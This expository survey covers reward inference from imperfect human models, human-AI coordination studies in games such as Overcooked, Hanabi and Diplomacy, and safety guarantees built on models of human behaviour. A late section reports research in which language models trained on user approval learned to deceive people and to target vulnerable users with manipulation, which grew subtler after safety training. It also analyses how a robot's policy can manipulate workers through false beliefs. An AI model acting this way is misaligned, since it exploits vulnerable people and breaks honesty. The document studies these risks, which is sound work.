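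The optimistic result sets a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c measures how much better the best-fitting reward fits the data than rewards close to it. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, further increases must not make it more attractive again. Many common biases satisfy this condition, but it can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

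A small c makes the limit weak. Suppose a worker with a value gap of 6.9 and β = 1 would cross 99.9% of the time, but looking at her phone reduces this to 99%. A model that leaves out the phone infers a gap of 4.6, which is a third too low. If she would otherwise cross 73.9% of the time and the phone reduces this to 73%, the model infers a gap of 0.99 instead of 1.04. When someone nearly always makes the same choice, very different gaps predict almost the same behaviour.

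Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, including one in which ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of human behaviour more like these players, the error in the inferred goal fell steadily. However, they had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and their theory assumes that the data can identify the reward.

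In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate drop that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor γ, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

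For example, suppose stopping at a water fountain is worth 0.5 to the worker. Her γ is 0.9, but the robot assumes it is 0.91. The robot might infer that she also loses 91 on arriving at the fountain and gains 100 on leaving it one step later. This fits her behaviour perfectly if γ is 0.91, because the loss and the discounted gain cancel (0.91 × 100 = 91). With her real γ, stopping would be worth 0.5 − 91 + 90 = −0.5, so the inferred reward function implies that she would rather walk past.

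The same can happen if the robot is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose that on a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right is equally likely to go straight right or diagonally to either side. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the robot can't tell them apart from her behaviour there. On a dry floor she always goes straight when she tries to step right, so she would want to do so under the first function but not the second.

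These are worst cases. Nobody would explain a preference worth 0.5 with rewards of −91 and 100, and a method that favours small rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid their results, as long as the true one is still included. Under Hong and colleagues' assumptions, the effect of a wrong γ is at most proportional to the size of the error. But with two actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking a γ of 0.9 for 0.91 still allows a KL divergence of up to 4.4. By comparison, mistaking a choice made 73% of the time for a coin toss gives a divergence of 0.11.

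Some errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the noisy-rationality model identifies the right policy for anyone whose most frequent choice in each situation is the best one, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Chess players don't meet this condition, because many of them make the same mistake in the same position. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a person is slightly wrong about the objective but otherwise acts as the model assumes, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as that person's own behaviour would.

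Errors about what a person could see or do are more dangerous:

| What the worker did | What the model left out | What the robot might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Took a detour | She saw a spill in the aisle | She dislikes the aisle |
| Crossed in front of a robot | The back door was locked | She likes being near robots |
| Walked over a wet patch | She didn't notice it | She likes wet floors |
| Took a wrong turn | It was her first day | She wanted to go that way |

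Missing observations like the spill are a problem in medical data, where a good decision can look poor because the record omits something the doctor knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. The locked door example involves an error about the available options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

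*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies inattention in a driving task. For comparison, the researchers used a standard method that assumes unlimited attention, and let it add a bonus for driving over ice. The method could then explain inattention as a liking for ice. They point out that some reward function may always fit such behaviour well, so a good fit doesn't show that the inferred goal is right.

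A more cautious approach is to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's beliefs about how the world works, then determines which actions the agent might take in a new situation.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assume that a person's policy stays fixed. If a robot makes this assumption while observing a new worker's first week, it will count her beginner's mistakes as evidence of what she wants.

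## Cooperating with people who adapt in turn

A new worker makes beginner's mistakes while she learns how the robots move and how to get past them. If the robots keep learning too, each side is learning from behaviour that the other is about to change. But cooperation can also fail at a first meeting, before either side has had time to adapt.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, describe the ad hoc team problem of designing an agent that works well with unfamiliar partners without agreeing beforehand on how to coordinate. A robot that meets visitors, new staff or another manufacturer's machines normally faces this problem.

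### Conventions that only copies share

Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, is the training method for cooperation that takes the fewest resources. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide corridor and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. One training run may settle on left and another on right, and each robot does perfectly with its own copies. A robot from the first run then blocks a robot from the second, as well as a worker who keeps right.

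Some conventions are much stranger. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why cooperation is different. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it counts on the person to make the best move and expects 8 points, but gets only 1 if the person makes a mistake.

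### Sixty people in a virtual kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns them 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens with different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone.

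The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second learned in a group of three agents, in which copies of the best one replaced the worst. The third trained with a human model, a small neural network that imitated people's moves. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, then used half of this data to build the human model and the other half to build a separate "proxy human" for testing. In most kitchens, the third agent began with self-play, because agents that trained with a competent human model from the start tended to let the model do all the work.

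When paired with the proxy human, the first two kinds of agent scored far lower than when paired with themselves. They struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The third kind did much better.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it did better with a person than two people did together. Its overall advantage over self-play agents (p = 0.01) and group-trained agents (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

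However, the researchers left out 41 games, many of them because people got in the agent's way instead of cooking, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). A warehouse robot will also meet people who test its limits, so this weaker result may be more relevant.

Many of the failures resembled the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. When carrying onions, the agent trained with a human model tended to follow the person's choice of route.

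Carroll and colleagues' human model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so they also considered whether training with it helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

### Training without human data

One response to these failures is to prevent agents from learning arbitrary conventions. Other-play does this using symmetries, which are changes of labels that leave the task the same. In the corridor, left and right are interchangeable, so other-play randomly mirrors one robot's view during training. A habit of keeping left then works only half the time. If passing smoothly scores 1 and getting stuck scores 0, the habit scores ½ on average. When only one robot is carrying a parcel, the empty one could pull over, which takes a little longer and scores 0.9. Mirroring doesn't affect this rule, so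 robots that train separately can all learn it.

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, which designers may not know. It also discards conventions that people share. For example, if everyone in a building keeps right, a robot that treats left and right as interchangeable ignores a convention it could use to coordinate with them.

Off-belief learning controls how an agent interprets its partner's actions. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains it with a card game. Alice sees a card that is red or blue, and she and Bob each win $5 if Bob guesses the colour. Alice can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Self-play agents learn a code, such as 1 for blue, and save the dollar. But a stranger who doesn't know the code guesses right only half the time, so sending a number earns Alice $2.50 on average, while showing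 the card earns her $4.

In off-belief learning, Bob interprets Alice's messages as if she had chosen them at random. He can then infer nothing from the numbers, so Alice learns to show the card. Researchers can repeat the process with the resulting policy in place of the random one, which lets agents build more complex signals from a shared starting point.

Meta AI reports that many Hanabi players found these agents more intuitive to play with than earlier ones, but gives no figures.

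In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) took a third approach, fictitious co-play, which prepares an agent for many kinds of partner. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all 96 saved versions. The separately trained agents had different conventions, and the early versions stood in for unskilled partners. When the new agent trained without the early versions, its average number of deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

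In a study where 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked, fictitious co-play achieved the highest average score, ahead of self-play and an agent trained with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' work. People also preferred it to every alternative.

Strouse and colleagues compared a varied set of artificial partners with a narrow imitation of people, so their result doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. They recorded only five human games per kitchen, and only half of that data went into the human model used in training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that such models did not reproduce the full range of ways people divided the cooking and delivering.

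### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

The success of fictitious co-play raises the question of what Overcooked measures. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most failures in the original game have little to do with conventions. An agent that has only seen copies of itself put plates in one place may get stuck when a person puts them somewhere else. When the researchers played with existing agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

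To test their explanation, Gessler and colleagues changed only the situations in which training games began. They let ten agents play with one another, saved every tenth state from those games, and used these states as starting points for further self-play, so no agent ever trained with another. The table gives the average scores before and after this change in the three kitchens where different agents had trouble working together.

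| Kitchen | Standard training: with itself | With other agents | Varied starts: with itself | With other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The gaps between agents' scores with themselves and with others originally totalled 283 points, and varied starting states reduced this to 123. So unfamiliar situations explain more than half of the total. The starting states came from games between the same ten agents used in the test, so each agent had some experience of how its test partners would play. The experiment did not include people.

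Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination and built a harder version in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. In some kitchens, one cook has to show the other what to make. In others, the cooks have to work out a signal during the game, so a fixed convention won't work. Studies of people playing the original game still show which agents people can work with, but they are weaker evidence about why people can work with them.

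### Staying close to human play

Another response is to learn people's conventions from records. This has worked best in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to win it. In the version without conversation, players communicate only through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, start with a policy τ that imitates recorded human games. Their agent then chooses a policy π that maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for differing from τ:

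expected reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

KL is the divergence used earlier to compare a human model with a real person, and λ scales the penalty. If each action a has a fixed value Q(a), the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

For example, suppose people keep right in a corridor 90% of the time, and a robot calculates that keeping left would be worth 0.1 more. The robot keeps left 11% of the time with λ = 1, close to the human rate of 10%, 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. The earlier *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that search with a suitable λ predicted human Diplomacy moves as accurately as pure imitation did, while scoring much higher.

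Bakhtin and colleagues vary λ among the players. Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as following human habits to different degrees, but uses a very low λ for its own moves. This lets it play better than people while still predicting human-like play from others.

Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The average score per player was 1/7, or about 14%.

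| Program | How it trained | Average score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of people | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 3 |

Human data clearly helped, since both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA. The margin over BRBot is too small to be conclusive, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the same is true of the comparison with the best human players.

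Meta's Diplomacy team used the same kind of planning later that year in Cicero, which also negotiates with the other players in writing. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

These results don't settle whether human data is better than varied artificial partners, because the two approaches succeeded in different games. Diplomacy also had a large archive of human games to learn from, while a warehouse that has just bought its first robots has no comparable records.

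### Programs written by coding agents

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a new way. They gave a language model the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. The model could test the program only by having it play with copies of itself. The finished program then played without the model's help.

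This worked far better than earlier methods in the revised Overcooked. In one kitchen where partners have to work out a signal during the game, self-play agents averaged 194 points with themselves but −30 with separately trained agents. Agents trained with other-play averaged −11 with separately trained agents, and those trained with fictitious co-play averaged 23. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 218 with one another.

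Hanabi allows a comparison using partners that are more like humans. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints and can score at most 25 points together. Chirra and colleagues tested with bots trained on records of more than 147,000 games between people, and with a bot that follows written conventions popular with human players.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained versions | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
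|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that the way researchers usually test these methods can be misleading. Those agents cooperated almost perfectly with separately trained versions of themselves, but did worse with the human-like bots than ordinary self-play agents did. Agents that all learn by the same method can settle on conventions that people don't use.

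The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading the conventions. This resembles the Diplomacy method but uses written rules instead of recorded games.

These programs depend on human data, because language models learn from human writing. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the games. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in the revised Overcooked, and its programs still beat every earlier method there. The programs also cooperated well in two newly designed kitchens. But no people took part, and Chirra and colleagues say their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

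### Partners who learn

Unlike people, the human-like bots in those tests never change their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues noticed that self-play agents in the cramped kitchen kept to one route to the serving counter, even with a person in the way, and that people learned to stay clear. In a later study with 130 people, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), one agent earned good ratings in a kitchen because it always moved counterclockwise, which made it easy to adapt to. So a rigid agent can be a decent partner if it is predictable and the person is willing to adapt.

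Most studies give people and agents little time to adapt to each other. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent in each round. This design allows a fair comparison of how agents do with someone they haven't played with before, but it can't show how a partnership develops over a month.

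When both sides learn, no standard method is clearly best. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy put five learning algorithms into teams where every member kept adapting. In two-player games where both players preferred the same outcome, each algorithm reached, in 95–99% of cases, a result that neither player could improve on without making the other worse off. When the players' preferences conflicted, the rate fell to 76–81%.

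Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any algorithm could be sure of learning to cooperate. The simplest obstacle is a partner who stops cooperating for good after one mistake. Suppose a robot can bring parcels to a left or a right bench, and a successful handover is worth 2. One type of worker meets the robot at the left bench, but if it ever goes to the right one, she fetches her own parcels from then on, which is worth 1. Another type behaves the same way with the benches swapped. A robot that doesn't know which type it is working with will make the wrong first choice half the time, so it averages 1.5 when it could have had 2.

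It would be reasonable to exclude such partners and consider only forgiving ones. For a forgiving partner, any fixed action the robot commits to has the same long-run value, whatever happened before. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that this is still not enough. Their proof uses a game with N options, in which the two sides earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise:

1. Suppose the robot's algorithm always settles on one option in the end. The partner chooses at random until the robot has almost certainly settled.
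2. The partner knows the algorithm, so it can find an option that the robot had at most a 1/N chance of settling on. From then on, it matches the robot only on that option and otherwise keeps choosing at random.
3. The robot has probably settled on something else. It earns 1/N per round on average, although the right option would have earned 1.
4. Suppose instead that the robot never stops trying new options. The partner predicts how long each trial will last and starts to match the robot only after that. The robot nearly always gives up too soon.

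Some algorithms might do either, so the full proof combines both traps. For any algorithm, there is a forgiving partner with whom the robot loses at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round on average. This bound is 0.32 with ten options and approaches ½ as N grows.

The proof uses a contrived partner that knows the robot's full algorithm and, in some cases, follows a strategy no computer could carry out. It is an open question whether an algorithm could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer can simulate.

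But ordinary learners can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a worker goes to whichever bench the robot has used more often so far. If the robot tries the right bench after 100 days at the left one, she will not follow until it has been there for more than 100 days. A 50-day trial would therefore suggest that the right bench never works, and a fair trial has to be longer if the robot has already spent more days with her at the left bench.

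### Assumptions that make cooperation learnable

Guarantees are possible again if there is a fixed limit on how long a fair trial takes. If the worker remembers only the last ten days, the robot can try each bench for much longer than that and keep the better one. Loftin and Oliehoek object that assuming such a limit excludes many natural ways of learning, including that of the worker who counts every day. They suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to, given what they believe about the agent. They left finding an algorithm with a guarantee under that assumption to future work.

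In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) obtain a guarantee for an agent that is given records of how a group of people work together. They assume that each person has low regret, whoever the partner is, and that any two members of the group do nearly as well together as in some Nash equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both of them.

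The agent needs the records because the group may use something like a secret handshake. Workers might use their first few moves to signal which jobs they prefer, in a code nobody could guess without having seen it. The second assumption also matters, because if people have low regret but don't cooperate well with one another, the agent may not learn how to do better even from unlimited records.

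If both assumptions hold and the agent has enough records, it can imitate a member of the group for the first few rounds and then commit to a fixed way of acting. This takes much less data than imitating people throughout, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with the number of rounds. When each side has two options, there are 64 possible histories of three rounds and about 1.1 trillion of 20 rounds.

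Loftin and colleagues call the second stage "coercive". The agent chooses its fixed behaviour so that the partner's best response leaves the partner about as well off as before, and relies on the partner's low regret to produce that response. This steering is harmless by design because the method aims to protect the partner's payoff, which most agents do not aim to do.

### When changing people pays

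An agent gains from influencing people whenever its reward depends on what they do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, use this deliberately. Most driverless cars at the time predicted what other drivers would do and kept out of their way. Their car instead predicts how a driver would respond to each plan it could follow. If r is the car's plan and h is the driver's, the car chooses

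the r that maximises R_car(r, h\*(r)), where h\*(r) is the h that maximises R_driver(r, h)

The researchers learned the driver's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the driver can foresee the car's next few moves and chooses the best response. The car influenced drivers without being programmed to send signals. It moved in front of a driver to slow them down, and at a crossroads it backed up slightly so that the driver would go first. In a small driving-simulator study, people generally responded as planned.

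A warehouse robot could learn something similar by trial and error. Suppose a worker steps into the aisle 60% of the time when the robot stands still, but only 10% of the time when it edges forward. Edging forward then raises the robot's chance of a clear aisle from 40% to 90%. If the robot is rewarded for getting through quickly, the learning rule will favour edging forward whether the worker waits out of courtesy or fear.

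Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering of bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

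Averages can hide such targeting. Suppose an honest answer earns approval 70% of the time from every user, while flattery earns approval 95% of the time from the vulnerable 2% and 20% of the time from the rest. Flattering everyone would lower average approval to 21.5%, but flattering only the vulnerable users would raise it from 70% to 70.5%. A company watching the average would hardly notice this, but training on individual conversations would strongly reward flattery in the cases where it does harm.

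That study used simulated users, so it shows what behaviour the training method rewards but not how often that behaviour would fool real people.

### Signalling, influence and manipulation

Some ways of affecting people are plainly useful. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) added arrows to Overcooked that show a person where the agent will probably go next. If the arrows are accurate, this is signalling, which gives her information and leaves the decision to her. Influence is broader and covers anything an agent does because of its effect on someone's behaviour. Manipulation is influence that works through a false belief or a weakness, in a way the person would probably reject if she understood it.

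The robot that edges forward is a hard case, because the same movement can fit any of these descriptions:

| The robot's policy | Why the worker waits | Would she wait if she knew the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| It edges forward only when it is about to go, and stops if she steps out | She can see that it is about to go | Yes, if she is happy to let it pass |
| It moves far enough forward to block her way | She has no room to cross | Yes, because she has no choice |
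| It always stops for her, but edges forward whenever it sees her | She wrongly believes that it might not stop | Probably not |

The first policy is useful signalling, the second is influence by pressure, and the third is manipulation. A viewer might not be able to tell the first from the third in a video of one encounter, because they differ in what the robot does on other occasions and what the worker believes about it.

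A good test for deception is whether an agent's effect on a person would persist if the person knew everything about how the agent works, but this test doesn't detect pressure. A driver who brakes because a car has pulled in front would brake even with a complete description of the car's software. The test for pressure is whether the agent has taken away an option the person was entitled to.

The third policy might sometimes stop the worker from stepping into the path of another robot she hasn't seen, but she would still be acting on a false belief, and a warning light would protect her without misleading her. The policy can also arise without any intention to deceive, because a learning rule that rewards quick trips can produce it without representing her beliefs.

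### What earlier records cannot show

Records of human behaviour show how people responded to whatever they were working with at the time, so engineers may not be able to use them to check for such effects before release.

Suppose the engineers have 100 recordings of the worker meeting robots that stood still, and she crossed in 60 of them. One model predicts that she crosses 60% of the time whatever the robot does. Another predicts that she crosses 60% of the time when the robot stands still and 10% when it edges forward. Both models give the recordings the same probability. A million more recordings of stationary robots would not distinguish the models, so her response to a robot that edges forward is not identifiable from this kind of data.

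Loftin and Oliehoek make a related distinction between two kinds of regret. Ordinary regret measures how much better the agent would have done with another action if the partner's moves had stayed the same, so it can be calculated from records of those moves. Adaptive regret measures how much better the agent would have done if the partner had responded to the other action, so calculating it requires knowing what the partner would have done in games that never took place.

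Carroll and colleagues point out that the human model in the first Overcooked study didn't adapt to its partner, so an agent trained with it could not learn to use people's ability to adapt. They suggest regularly collecting new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the human model on them.

New records of this kind show how people respond to the agent in use, but only over the period they cover. A two-week trial can't show how the worker will behave after three months.

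## Guarantees that rest on a model of human behaviour

Suppose the engineers want to prove that a robot hits the worker on at most one trip in a thousand. They need a narrower assumption than that the worker might do anything. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) makes a similar argument about driverless cars. Engineers who verify a device driver can let its surroundings do almost anything, because the boundary between the two is clear. The paper argues that this doesn't work for a driverless car in rush-hour traffic, because it may be impossible even to list everything about the other road users that matters, and a model that allows too much behaviour produces so many false alarms that the result is useless.

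### What an error in the human model costs

Suppose the engineers have a model that gives the probability of each thing the worker might do next. Using it, they prove that the chance of a crash within T steps is at most p. The real worker differs from the model by at most δ in total variation at every step. This means that for any event, such as "she steps out", the model's probability is within δ of the true one, whatever has happened so far. The cost of the error follows in three steps:

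1. At each step, the model and the worker have at least 1 − δ of their probability in common. We can therefore imagine a simulated worker and the real one side by side, doing the same thing with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. They do the same thing at all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ.
3. As long as they do the same thing, either both trips end in a crash or neither does. The real chance of a crash can therefore exceed the model's by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is never more than Tδ.

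So the guarantee weakens from p to

p + 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ p + Tδ

With p = 0.1%, δ = 0.1% and T = 100, the simple version gives 10.1% and the exact one 9.6%. A guarantee of at most one crash in a thousand trips has weakened to roughly one in ten, although the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one in a thousand.

Bian and Abate proved the general form of this result in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) and showed that the exact version is tight. The error in the warehouse example can come very close to that bound. Suppose the model gives a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step that the worker walks into the robot's path, which adds up to 0.1% over 100 steps. If the real chance is 101 in 100,000, the total is 9.6%. The difference is usually smaller, because some errors don't affect safety and others cancel out. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation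 for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds of this kind approach 100% over time, while the true difference usually stays much lower.

To guarantee a crash probability below 1%, the engineers would need a δ of at most 0.009%. By Hoeffding's inequality, establishing this for a single yes-or-no choice could take about 230 million observations of the worker in the same situation. If she never steps out during the observations, about 33,000 would be enough. The limit also has to hold in every situation the robot can reach, but researchers usually report a human model's accuracy as an average.

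### From the worst case to the likely case

Assuming that people may do anything physically possible avoids this problem, since there are no probabilities to get wrong. But the system must then be safe whatever people do, which is often impossible. For example, a car surrounded by other cars cannot stop one of them from hitting it (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). In dense traffic where every other driver wanted a collision, a car would probably have one every few seconds, according to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022).

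Robots in crowds have a milder version of this difficulty, the freezing robot problem, in which the robot judges every path unsafe and stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance declines before the robot stops completely. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot with a perfect forecast of each person's path can get stuck, because it doesn't account for people making room for it.

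A learned probability model lets the robot move because it assigns a very low probability to a person suddenly leaping into the robot's path, but it adds the Tδ term to the guarantee. Seshia and colleagues recommend including the model's uncertainty in the proof, for example by giving a range for each probability. This makes the guarantee weaker but less likely to overstate the robot's safety.

The remaining risk falls mainly on people who are unlike those in the data. Suppose the chance of a crash is 0.05% for 99 workers out of 100 and 5% for the other, who uses a wheelchair. The model's data included no wheelchair users. The average is just under 0.1%, so the warehouse meets its limit, but one worker bears about half of the risk.

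### Assuming reasonable conduct

Human drivers assume that others will behave reasonably rather than planning for the worst case, and the law judges them on that basis. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, expresses this idea mathematically. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

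For the first rule, the formula for a safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

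Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 31.6 metres. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond within half a second and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case in which both cars brake to a halt, so the rear car never hits the one in front. When several cars are nearby, the car works out a limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that RSS prevents collisions between cars following one another.

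All of this assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could need a gap of 36.6 metres and may hit it. Allowing for the car in front stopping instantly would raise the safe gap to 56.6 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose values like B, because they determine how much caution a car must take against other road users' mistakes. The public can examine and dispute such a number much more easily than the weights of a neural network, which is an advantage of RSS.

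Rules of conduct can also narrow a worst-case analysis. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how to calculate everywhere another car could go, then remove whatever would break a traffic rule. *SanDRA* (2025) uses this kind of prediction to check the decisions of a language model that drives a car. Its guarantee covers everything other road users might do within the assumed rules.

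RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a weaker guarantee than never having one. The engineers' assumption that workers do not step in front of a moving robot limits their guarantee in the same way. If a worker forgets and steps in front of the robot, she gets hurt, and the assumption also makes the accident her fault.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a region around a forecast of a person's behaviour, sized so that it has a chosen probability of containing what the person does. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in robots and vehicles.

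Suppose the robot has a program that forecasts the worker's path, and the engineers have 99 recordings that the program didn't learn from. For each recording, they measure the greatest error, meaning the greatest distance between her real position and the forecast. The 90th smallest of these 99 errors is, say, 0.5 metres. The greatest error on her next trip is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no more than 0.5 metres. The robot then plans a route that is safe for every path within 0.5 metres of the forecast.

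With K recordings and a permitted failure rate of α, the engineers calculate (K + 1)(1 − α), round it up, and take the distance at that position in the ranking. They don't need to know how the worker makes decisions. A poor forecast only makes the region larger.

Measuring the greatest error over the whole path also avoids adding up a separate risk for each step. Lindemann and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated pedestrians, using 596 recorded paths of 20 steps each and aiming for regions that contained 95% of new paths. Handling each step separately allowed a failure rate of only 0.25% per step, so the method had to use the largest of the 596 errors at each step. The resulting regions were larger than necessary and contained 99.4% of new paths. Using a single score for the whole path produced smaller regions that contained 94.6%.

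The 95% is an average over encounters, so one unusual worker could fall outside the region every time. The figure holds only if new encounters come from the same distribution as the recordings.

| Assumption about people | What makes it fail | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| They may do anything physically possible | Wrong physical limits, such as braking distance on a wet floor | People near the robot if the limits are wrong; otherwise the operator, whose robots barely move |
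| They follow a learned probability model | Behaviour unlike the data | The people whom the data represent worst |
| They behave reasonably | Someone breaks a rule | Everyone in the crash, with the blame on the person who broke the rule |
| They stay inside a conformal region | A change in behaviour after the recordings | Anyone outside the region, which may be far more people than the chosen failure rate |

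### When the robot's plan changes the person's path

The robot itself can cause such a change. Suppose the engineers recorded the worker while the robot stayed two metres away from her. The region is only 0.5 metres wide, so the robot now plans to pass much closer. She steps 0.7 metres aside to avoid it, which takes her outside the region.

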